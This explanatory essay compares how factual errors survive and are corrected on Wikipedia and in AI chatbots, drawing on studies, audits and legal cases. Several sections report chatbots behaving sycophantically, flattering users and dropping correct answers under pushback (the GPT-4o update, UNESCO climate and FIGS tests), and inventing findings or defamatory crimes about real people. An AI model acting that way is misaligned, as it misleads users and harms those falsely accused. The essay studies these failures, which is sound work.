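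In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) searched for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. Their system, CLAIRE, takes a fact from an article, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting information, and shows the evidence to a person. Out of 700 facts chosen at random from the English Wikipedia, CLAIRE flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23. From this they estimate that 3.3% of facts on the site conflict with another, give or take 1.7 percentage points, which would be between 38 million and 122 million facts.

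The paper describes 3.3% as a lower bound, because CLAIRE will have missed some conflicts. But the figure measures conflicts rather than errors. When two pages disagree, one of them may be right, and about a tenth of the conflicts in the paper's larger collection came from different definitions of a term. The figure also leaves out mistakes that no other page contradicts or that several pages share. Over half of the conflicts in the larger collection were about numbers, and many of those numbers differed by just one.

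In one of the paper's examples, Wikipedia's biography of François de Bourbon-Montpensier says that he received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. The mistake was already in a Wikipedia dataset that researchers published in 2021. It was still on the site when The Signpost reviewed the paper in December 2025, even though the paper had used it as an illustration.

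In a small trial, eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE's help, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The articles all came from a group that the researchers knew to contain several inconsistencies, so the gain on an ordinary page might be smaller.

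The system did less well by itself. People rejected nearly half of its 44 alarms after checking them. On a test set of difficult cases, it scored an AUROC of 75.1%, which means that given one fact that conflicts with another page and one that doesn't, it rates the conflicting one as more suspicious about three times out of four. A bot that rewrote articles based on these ratings alone would do a lot of damage.

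Every day for a month from 5 October 2025, Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, asked ChatGPT to find at least one error in the featured article on Wikipedia's main page. He used the GPT-5 model in its slower "thinking" mode. Only about 0.1% of articles are featured, a status they get after other editors have reviewed them for accuracy. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) reports that ChatGPT found what Bayer considered a valid error in 28 of the 31 articles. He corrected 35 errors in all.

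The 90% in the title is the share of articles with at least one valid error. A smaller share of ChatGPT's reports were right. His published verdicts for 6 to 20 October cover 28 reports. He accepted 18 (64%), rejected six (21%), and judged the other four undecidable or irrelevant. Several of the rejected reports described nonexistent layout faults, probably because ChatGPT had misread the page's code. In another, ChatGPT measured an archaeological site's distance from the sea using the wrong point on the coast.

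There are reasons for caution about these numbers. Bayer was the only judge, though he often spent a lot of time on the sources first. Asking for "at least one error" could lead a model to report one even when the page has none. Nobody had a complete list of the errors in these articles, so we don't know how many ChatGPT missed. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

The errors ChatGPT found illustrate how long-standing mistakes survive. The article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave it 70 floors in the summary box and 67 in the text. A vandal apparently introduced the figure of 70 in 2020, and it survived for five years, including a day on the main page. Bayer then checked other edits from the same internet address and found an equally old bad edit in a different article. Another error, a statement that the actress Angela Lansbury had "assumed ownership"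 of the series *Murder, She Wrote*, dated from 2008. Other errors were not written directly by an editor. In one case, the software had converted five miles to ten kilometres because of a confusing template setting.

Even with better models, a Wikipedia editor who suspects that a reliable source is wrong can't simply overrule it. In one report, ChatGPT flagged Wikipedia's statement that *People* magazine had ranked the actor Chris Pratt second on its list of the sexiest men alive in 2014, on the grounds that the magazine names a winner and doesn't rank the others. Bayer thought the objection was probably right, but the article cited a HuffPost story that clearly supported the ranking. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors are supposed to follow what reliable publications have printed, so he left the matter open.

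Bayer wrote every correction himself rather than use ChatGPT's suggested wording. Many of his colleagues want AI to be less involved than that. In 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, tried using ChatGPT to review an article and thought it could be helpful. Editors replied that its answer was full of mistakes, according to 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI*. Bayer's figures help explain both reactions. A tool that is right about two-thirds of the time helps someone who checks everything it reports, but it burdens everyone else if people pass on its reports unchecked. Checking reports across Wikipedia's tens of millions of articles would still take up volunteers' time.

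### How Wikipedia answered its critics

Many of Wikipedia's defences didn't exist in its early years. In 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler complained in *USA Today* that his Wikipedia entry had falsely connected him with the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Robert F. Kennedy. The claim had been there for months, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) calls the case one of the site's first big controversies over disinformation. From January 2006, only people with accounts could create new articles. The anti-vandalism bots spread that year, and the patrol of new articles began in 2007. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter struggled to contain false health claims, and Avieson's *Editors, sources and the go back button* presents Wikipedia's editorial structure as a lesson for them.

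Magnus's two experiments are a reason not to overstate the improvement. Volunteers caught about as many of his fibs in the first, just as patrol was starting, as in the second, 15 years later. The new practices may have done more against crude vandalism and invented articles than against a single plausible but false sentence in an old article.

In the blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus compares the old panic about Wikipedia with the current one about generative AI. The first panic mostly faded without anyone resolving it, so people might get used to false statements from AI as well. But he also reports an observation by the computer scientist Jim Hendler, who had made the same comparison in a talk. Wikipedia won acceptance partly because people changed their standards and partly because it changed its culture and practices to deal with at least some of the complaints.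 Magnus adds that something like ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the same way, and he leaves open whether refining the algorithms could achieve as much.

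## Why errors in a chatbot's answers are hard to notice

The volunteer who removed the false claim about David Hume was reading the same page as every other visitor to the article. If that volunteer had missed the error, a later visitor could still have caught it and looked up who had added it. But when a tourist asks a chatbot what year the iron bridge opened, the model writes an answer for that one conversation, and usually nobody else reads it.

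*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot chooses between conflicting sources as it writes, and the reader sees only the finished text. A tourist who asks for a date can't tell whether the chatbot gave a different year last month, or whether twenty people have already disputed its current answer.

The people who could spot an error are also unlikely to see it. A local historian who knows when a bridge opened has no reason to ask a chatbot for the date. But she might open the bridge's Wikipedia article to check the engineer's name and find the wrong year in the first line. An article shows readers many facts they weren't looking for, while a chatbot's answer mostly contains what the person asked about, which is usually something they didn't know.

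In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to summarise a paper he had co-written. The summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper analysed poems from workshops with two community groups, had nothing to do with memory, and contained no such figure. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), he writes that if the paper had been someone else's, he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone. He also says that the tools have become much better since then, and worries that people stop looking for mistakes as mistakes become rarer.

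### How much the answers vary

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, though usually they don't. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) tested five models with 270 questions about computer security, each repeated ten times. Depending on the model, the ten answers were consistent for 90 to 97% of the questions. One exception concerned HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption.

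Other tests found more variation. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), repeated runs of the same prompt gave different answers in roughly 6 to 21% of cases, and turning on web search usually made the answers less consistent. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times in their original form and in five rephrased versions. The answers were highly consistent overall, but consistency varied with the phrasing. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tested whether models give different demographic groups the same facts, and found less agreement on contested or fast-changing subjects such as housing costs.

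The user's language makes a larger difference. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which models answered 88.6% of climate questions correctly in English but 78.3% in Swahili. An English speaker who checks an answer may therefore never see the mistake that a Swahili speaker gets.

If an error appears in only one answer out of ten, a user who reports it may have trouble convincing anyone, because the next person to ask will probably get the right answer. A stable error, which recurs when the question is repeated, is easier to reproduce but harder to suspect. Asking again is the easiest check a user has, but it reveals only unstable errors. *Ask Again* (2026), which sent repeated requests to three AI web interfaces, warns that a stable answer can still be wrong.

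*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows that such errors can persist when a question is repeated. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 200 trivia questions. It got 81 wrong and still had them wrong when asked again. When asked those 81 questions in a fresh chat, it gave no right answers.

### How often people open the sources

Many assistants now link to supporting web pages, so a sceptical reader could check the year of the bridge in under a minute. The best measurement of how often people do this is the Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to those results pages.

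They also visited fewer pages of any kind. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% without one, and ended their browsing session after 26% of visits, compared with 16%. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and type of the query and for each person's habits. The study observed people rather than assigning them to see overviews or not, so it can't prove that the overviews caused the differences.

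People can have a low click rate without being gullible. Someone who wants a film's running time has little reason to check it, and most visits led to no click even without an overview. But whatever their reason, readers who don't open a source won't see whether it contradicts the summary.

People don't click on many references even when their task is to check answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students looked at references most often with ChatGPT, where they clicked on about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above four out of five, even with assistants whose references were poor. This was a small preliminary study of assistants as they were in July 2025, and mouse movements don't capture everything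 people read.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similar results. People with access to AI fact-checked less when answering medical questions, and people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer. The review also notes that average accuracy in controlled experiments is about the same with AI as with web search. So people who check less aren't necessarily worse informed overall, but they are less likely to find the errors that get through.

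### How well people spot errors in fluent text

Readers who don't open the sources have to judge an answer by how it sounds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. People answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI model for up to five minutes each. For some people the model had a record of arguing for the right answer, and for others, the wrong one.

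When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people quickly learned whether to trust their model. The reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, the reliable model persuaded people 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the paper treats the two models as equally persuasive in this case. People could not tell from the conversation alone which kind of model they had.

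The experiment was harsher than everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that people got right only about half the time, told participants not to look anything up, and instructed the model to argue for false answers. But the contrast between the two conditions is directly relevant to a default source. People became sceptical when something outside the conversation showed them that the model had been wrong, and a person who consults one source and moves on rarely gets such feedback.

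People often check a second source because they admit they don't know something, and having an answer may also make them less likely to admit it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was mostly wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. It also describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate and more confident.

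Some people notice a chatbot's errors more often than others. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which people used a model seeded with plausible misinformation. Those who accepted little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified the model's response. According to the summary of this study in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the participants who relied most on the model often pasted in whole paragraphs and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them.

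People with relevant training can still miss a chatbot's errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students of medical professions and AI researchers look for errors in chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. GPT-5 then searched the same answers, and medical experts ruled on 834 passages, nearly all of them ones where the reviewers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. In about 70% of the comparisons, a first reviewer had seen no error in a passage that an expert judged to contain one. This rate doesn't apply to medical answers in general, because the researchers chose disputed passages. However, the reviewers were looking for errors, which ordinary users mostly don't do.

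### Expected survival time

We can put these pieces together in a formula for how long an error lasts. Let *q* be how often per day a source shows the error, *n* the chance that a reader notices it, *r* the chance that a reader who notices it also reports it, and *a* the chance that a report leads to a repair. Here *r* is a chance, not a number of readers. The expected survival time in days is then

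1/(*q* × *n* × *r* × *a*)

The product in the denominator is the average number of successful reports per day. If it is 0.1, a successful report comes about once every ten days, so the error lasts ten days on average. On a wiki, a reader who fixes the page counts as having reported the error.

The numbers in this table are invented. The third column shows the same model with an operator that acts on more reports.

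| | Wiki page | Model | Model, more reports acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times shown per day (*q*) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of noticing (*n*) | 1/100 | 1/200 | 1/200 |
| Chance of reporting (*r*) | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Chance that a report leads to repair (*a*) | 1/2 | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |
| Expected survival time | 10 days | 20,000 days | 200 days |
| Times shown before repair | 10,000 | 200 million | 2 million |

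The model shows the error ten times as often as the wiki page, but its users are half as likely to notice it and half as likely to report it, so these differences partly cancel out. Most of the gap between 10 days and 20,000 comes from *a*, which depends on what the operator does with reports. But *n*, the share of users who notice the error, could matter just as much if it is much lower than 1/200, as the evidence on checking suggests it may be for obscure facts. If only one user in 20,000 noticed the wrong year, the 200 days in the last column would become 20,000.

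The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that all the chances stay constant and that each reader and each report is independent of the others. Some errors are much easier to notice than others, which is why hoaxes that survive their first day on Wikipedia tend to last so long. Suppose that 19 in 1,000 readers notice half the errors on wiki pages like the one in the table, and only one in 1,000 notices the other half. The average chance is still 1/100, but the first half last about five days and the second half 100, so the average survival time is about 53 days instead of 10.

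Reports can also add up, since an operator that ignores one complaint may act on the fiftieth. Nobody will run the same model for 20,000 days, which is nearly 55 years. Its replacement might have the right year, or might learn the wrong one again from the same websites. The figure means that, with these numbers, users' reports would almost never be what fixes the error.

### Why arguing with a chatbot is not a correction

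If the historian does notice the wrong year and corrects the assistant, it may apologise and give 1897 for the rest of the chat, because the model receives the whole conversation as input each time it writes a reply. Her message doesn't change the model's weights, though, so a new chat starts without the correction. Some assistants keep notes on a user between chats, so the historian may get the right year next time, but the notes about her won't correct the answer the tourist gets.

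The apology isn't good evidence that she was right, either. Models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that training rewards replies people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement.

The UNESCO and UCL report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* tested whether 15 models would stand by their correct answers when challenged. Without any pressure, the models explained established climate facts correctly 88 to 96% of the time, depending on the test (Heath, 2026, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*). The challenges escalated from simple disagreement to claims of expertise and then to fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, Global Issues reports, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Under sustained pressure, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage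 points (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*).

These results are easy to overstate. Every model changed some of its answers when challenged, but a fall of about a third suggests that most of the right answers survived. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, but the share of all challenged answers that did so is smaller.

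Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found that models hold on to simple facts much better than this. They asked eight models 200 questions and had a scripted user push a particular answer three times. The models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting the user meant combining many clues. When the user pushed a personal choice, which had no right answer, the models endorsed it in 77% of conversations. The timing matched the UNESCO result, with 84% of all concessions coming at the first push.

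The two tests differ in ways that could explain the gap on facts. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user never presented fabricated evidence, and a model was counted as giving way only if its last reply endorsed the user's answer, so becoming vague didn't count. Some climate questions probably also take more than one step to check.

Yang and colleagues also separated puzzles that a model could reliably solve from those it couldn't. On the hard puzzles, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations when they could solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they couldn't. They also tested two of the models with reasoning set to maximum, and neither adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle. So when a model gives way, it often seems to have had no firm answer. If the question is what year a small-town bridge opened, a model without web search has little to check a claim against, and I expect it to behave more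 as it does with a puzzle it can't solve than as it does with a famous date.

A chatbot may change a right answer to a wrong one when a user disagrees, even if the user doesn't suggest another answer. In Tran's test of Qwen2.5-7B, 119 of the 200 first answers were right. After the message "I think that's wrong", 71 of those became wrong, while only 12 of the 81 wrong answers became right. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95% of the errors that had remained when the question was repeated, but supplying a plausible wrong answer made 77 of the 119 right answers wrong. Qwen2.5-7B is much weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to them.

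Newer models still have the problem to some degree. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic by default, with 94% of the failures coming after the first reply. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made most of them worse at reassuring users who deserved it. In *SPINE* (2026), models abandoned more correct positions the longer users pressured them. They resisted better when the user pushed something unethical than when the user pushed a false claim. The paper attributes this to developers training models to refuse to endorse things like stereotypes without similarly training them to stand by correct facts.

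### More readers, and conversations to search

A widely used model does have one advantage over most wiki pages: far more people see each of its errors. With the invented numbers, a model that gave the wrong year 20 million times a day would have the same expected survival time for the error as the wiki page, even if only one report in 10,000 led to a repair. If one report in 100 did, 200,000 times a day would be enough. An error about a popular subject could appear that often, but an error about the year a small bridge opened could not. Even then, the model in the first case would give the wrong year 200 million times before the repair.

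The operator also has a written record of how readers responded, which no encyclopedia publisher ever had. It could search conversations for signs of an error, such as many unconnected users disputing the same date. A user who objected in the chat would then be reporting the error without trying to. If these searches raised *r* from 1/100 to 1/4, the 200 days in the table would fall to eight. Users would have to accept the operator reading their conversations for this purpose, at least by machine.

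Correct objections are hard to tell from mistaken ones. A user who insists that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change leaves much the same record as the historian, and a popular misconception may produce more complaints than a real error. The model may apologise to both users, so an apology doesn't show which of them was right. The search would also miss errors that no user had noticed.

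The operator could instead have another AI model check the answers. In Cecil and Freedman's study, 389 of the 834 disputed passages were included because GPT-5 had marked an error that none of the human reviewers had. The medical experts agreed with most of GPT-5's reports, but they also found errors in passages it had not marked, about 21% of the pool. When two experts ruled on the same passage, they disagreed roughly a fifth of the time. An automatic checker would probably catch many errors that users miss. It would help less with the bridge if it had learned the year from the same websites as the model it was checking.

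## What happens when someone reports a wrong answer

A historian who catches a chatbot giving the wrong year for the iron bridge can press the thumbs-down button under the answer or fill in the operator's report form. She might also persuade a journalist or a research group to test the chatbot. If the error were about her, she could use data-protection law or sue for defamation. The table compares these routes with a Wikipedia talk page and a newspaper's corrections column.

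| Route | Who decides | By what standard | Does the complainant learn the result? | Can others see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | Nobody decides the single case | Users' approval | No | No |
| Operator's report form | The operator | Its own policies | Sometimes | No |
| Outside audit | Auditors judge the answer, the operator decides on repair | Published facts | Through the press, if at all | The findings, but rarely the repair |
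| Data-protection request | The operator, then a regulator | Accuracy of personal data | Yes, eventually | Only if someone publishes it |
| Defamation suit | A court, unless the parties settle | Falsehood, and often fault and harm | Yes | Judgments, but few settlements |
| Wikipedia talk page | Volunteer editors | Published sources | Yes, if anyone replies | Yes |
| Corrections column | The newspaper's editors | The evidence they accept | Usually | Corrections, but not rejected complaints |

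### What a thumbs-down becomes

A thumbs-down shows the operator that one user disliked one answer, but not which sentence was wrong. Some assistants also have a comment box, but users normally get no reply. Ratings are useful mainly when added together.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two ways the company uses feedback from users. Before a full release, it gives a new version of a model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they use the model. It has also used ratings in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Other signals measure qualities such as correctness and safety, and the company chooses how much weight each signal gets.

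Users who rate an answer can approve of it without knowing whether it is true. Suppose that one user in 200 knows when the bridge opened, and always approves of the right year and disapproves of the wrong one. The other 199 approve of confident answers 80% of the time and hesitant ones 70% of the time. A confident answer of 1879, the wrong year, then gets 79.6% approval, while a hesitant answer of 1897, the right year, gets about 70%. Training on these ratings alone would favour the wrong year. If both answers were equally confident, the right one would lead by half a percentage point, but the operator would need roughly 50,000 ratings of each to tell that lead from chance, which a famous bridge might attract but this one won't.

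Ratings can be even less reliable when most users share a misconception about the subject, because those users will mark the right answer down. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is probably true, but the problem may be the tone, the length or an unwelcome fact, and the operator needs other evidence to tell which.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how far approval can mislead when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This was a fault in behaviour, but a model that endorses whatever its user believes will also endorse the user's factual mistakes.

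The update had introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The update generally did well on the company's standard tests, and users in the small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy to check this. It relied on the users' ratings and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

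The company reversed the decision within days. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed complaints about the model's tone, and that free users got the old version back first, with paying users due to follow later on 29 April.

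A wrong date would have been much harder to fix this way. The flattery appeared in conversations on many subjects, so many people encountered it within days and could recognise it without looking anything up. OpenAI could also restore the previous version of the model, as a Wikipedia editor can restore an earlier version of a page. If every version of a model has wrongly said the bridge opened in 1879, there is no correct version to restore.

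OpenAI's second public explanation was unusually detailed. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first one "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a release even when trial users liked the model.

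OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That may well help against flattery, which people can tire of. It would do little about the wrong year for the bridge, because a user who never learns of the error has no reason to become dissatisfied.

### The voting test of October 2026

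Outsiders can test a chatbot against published facts and publicise the results. Voting rules are a good subject for this, since election offices publish them and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote.

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported such a test eight days before the US midterm elections. Her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had commissioned Dewey Digital to question ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on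 the wrong day.

One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each of the seven services answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Error rates varied more by service than by question. The services refused, returned an error message or gave no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

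An operator that learns of such results can fix the errors or just claim to have fixed them. Others can check by asking the same questions again. The nonprofit planned to continue its research through Election Day. If it repeated these questions, it could find out whether the error rates fell, but not whether the audit caused the drop.

Journalists have also checked operators' promises about election answers. In January 2024, OpenAI pledged to direct people with election questions to the website CanIVote.org. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* compared that pledge with answers it had collected from GPT-4 and found none that mentioned the site. Anthropic announced its own election measures only after Proof News had run the test, so the results don't show whether those measures worked.

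Another audit of chatbot answers about the 2026 midterms shows how much an error rate depends on what the auditors count. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found that 29% of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. ISD thought that 12% of all the responses could meaningfully mislead voters, including two in which the model Muse Spark gave a date for Election Day that was one day late. The 29% and the 13.9% come from different questions and definitions, so they don't show that chatbots improved between September and October.

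Operators know how many people ask these questions, but auditors don't. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published 12 days before the voting results, reports that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, based on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. If an operator also published the number of voting questions, anyone could multiply it by the error rate an auditor found to estimate how many people got a wrong answer.

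An audit can also miss errors that only some users see, because auditors usually don't account for what a chatbot remembers about each user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes a test designed to address this problem. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The researchers were measuring political slant, but the same design could test whether a factual correction had reached everyone. However, it needs volunteers, unlike a script that questions a chatbot from a blank account.

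### The right to have personal data corrected

In Europe, a person who finds a false statement about herself has a stronger claim to a correction than the historian with her bridge. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. People can demand the correction of false information about them, as Fortune (2024) explained when it covered the first major complaint to a regulator about ChatGPT's made-up statements. The company normally has a month to answer, and anyone dissatisfied with the answer can go to the regulator.

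The privacy nonprofit noyb filed a complaint after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birth date for its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. According to noyb, as reported in The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for ‘uncorrectable errors’* (2024), OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the date and said that doing so was impossible. The company could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but noyb said this would also have blocked everything else about him. CPO Magazine describes a similar case in Poland, where the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained in 2023 after OpenAI refused to correct a biography of him that was full of mistakes.

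In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually helped expose the scheme. Blocking his name stopped the false story, but it also hid the true one and affected anyone else called Brian Hood.

In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator about a far worse falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year sentence (Fortune, 2025).

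By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer (Dawn, 2025). noyb argued that the false information was still in the system. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the information and train the model further so that it would not produce similar falsehoods. Any false information left in the model could reappear if someone used it without web search, or if a search found nothing about Holmen, and he cannot check what the model would produce in every such case.

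But there may be no false record to delete. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* distinguishes a hallucination, which the model generates itself, from a repetition of something false in its training data. Probably no web page ever accused Holmen of murder, and the model's weights made that story a likely continuation of the question. If so, a search of the training data for the accusation would find nothing to remove. noyb can reply that the GDPR protects people whatever the technical cause, and that a company that can't keep its statements about people accurate shouldn't make them.

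Jansen also raises the prior legal question of whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. The answer is supposed to depend on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's story included Holmen's full name and details that resembled his life, so a stranger could easily have taken it for fact.

The regulators have been slow, and even a short delay matters to someone whose neighbours might look him up. Austria's authority decided in September 2024 that the Schrems complaint didn't fall under its jurisdiction alone, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission moved it to a complaint-handling unit the following January. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a public log of the case, still listed it as pending 19 months after filing. Ireland's regulator was also handling Holmen's complaint in October 2026, nearly 19 months after noyb filed it.

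### Defamation suits

The operator won the first major American case. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him because the journalist had quickly established that the claim was false, ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could make mistakes, and Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss to himself. He had also never asked the company for a correction.

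The reasoning about warnings fits a tool that people treat with suspicion. If most people used one assistant as their default source, a court might find it harder to assume that a reasonable reader doubts its answers.

In August 2024 the activist Robby Starbuck told Meta that its AI was falsely linking him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He sued in April 2025, saying that the falsehoods had continued. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised publicly and acknowledged that the company's earlier fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. The terms were confidential, so we can learn little from the case about what Meta changed in its model.

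Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the firm. The company claimed the kind of loss that Walters lacked, saying that customers had cancelled contracts because of the statement.

German law makes it easier to stop a false statement, because the target can seek an order against its repetition without proving fault or financial loss. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, falsely claimed that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. Such an order is closer to a correction than damages are, but the operator still has to work out how to comply.

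Data-protection and defamation law protect particular people or organisations from falsehoods about them. Nobody can use either to correct the year a bridge was built or a false statement about how a disease spreads.

### Talk pages, corrections columns and public logs

If the error were on Wikipedia, the historian could put her evidence on the article's talk page, where anyone could read it alongside the replies. An editor who came to the page five years later would still find the discussion in its archive. But the historian might wait a long time for an answer, and the editors might not take her word. In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth complained in an open letter in *The New Yorker* that Wikipedia had refused to accept him as a sufficient source on what had inspired his novel *The Human Stain*. The editors wanted a published source, which his letter then provided.

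A newspaper's corrections column states what the paper got wrong and what is right. It leaves out the complaints that editors rejected, and most errors never reach the column. The journalism scholar Scott Maier found in 2007 that when people quoted or mentioned in American newspaper articles identified factual errors in them, the papers had corrected fewer than 2% of those articles. A public column doesn't guarantee that a paper corrects many of its errors, but it lets outsiders count the corrections, as Maier did.

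AI operators' release notes mostly describe new features and general changes in behaviour. xAI's Grokipedia has a queue for suggested edits, but these concern its encyclopedia pages, not a chatbot's answers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents. *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), an entry in that database, collects press reports on the Holmen case and explains why it counts as an AI incident. Such an entry can alert people to a problem, but a log of corrections would also have to record whether the operator fixed it.

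*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects politics and have a say in it. A correction log could complement this monitoring. Each entry might give the question, the wrong answer, the evidence against it, the date of the repair and the model versions involved. Because answers vary, each entry would also need the error rate before and after the repair, such as how many of 100 new chats gave the wrong year. The operator could then put the same questions to every new model to see whether old errors had returned, and rival companies could check their own models for the same mistakes.

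An operator has good reasons to hesitate. A full entry on Holmen would repeat an accusation that Fortune chose not to print in full, so entries about private people would have to leave out names and details. Lawyers might worry about admitting errors in public, and campaigners could study the log to learn which complaints succeed. An operator with a billion users also couldn't investigate every disputed answer, but it could start with errors that could injure someone or that many people had reported.

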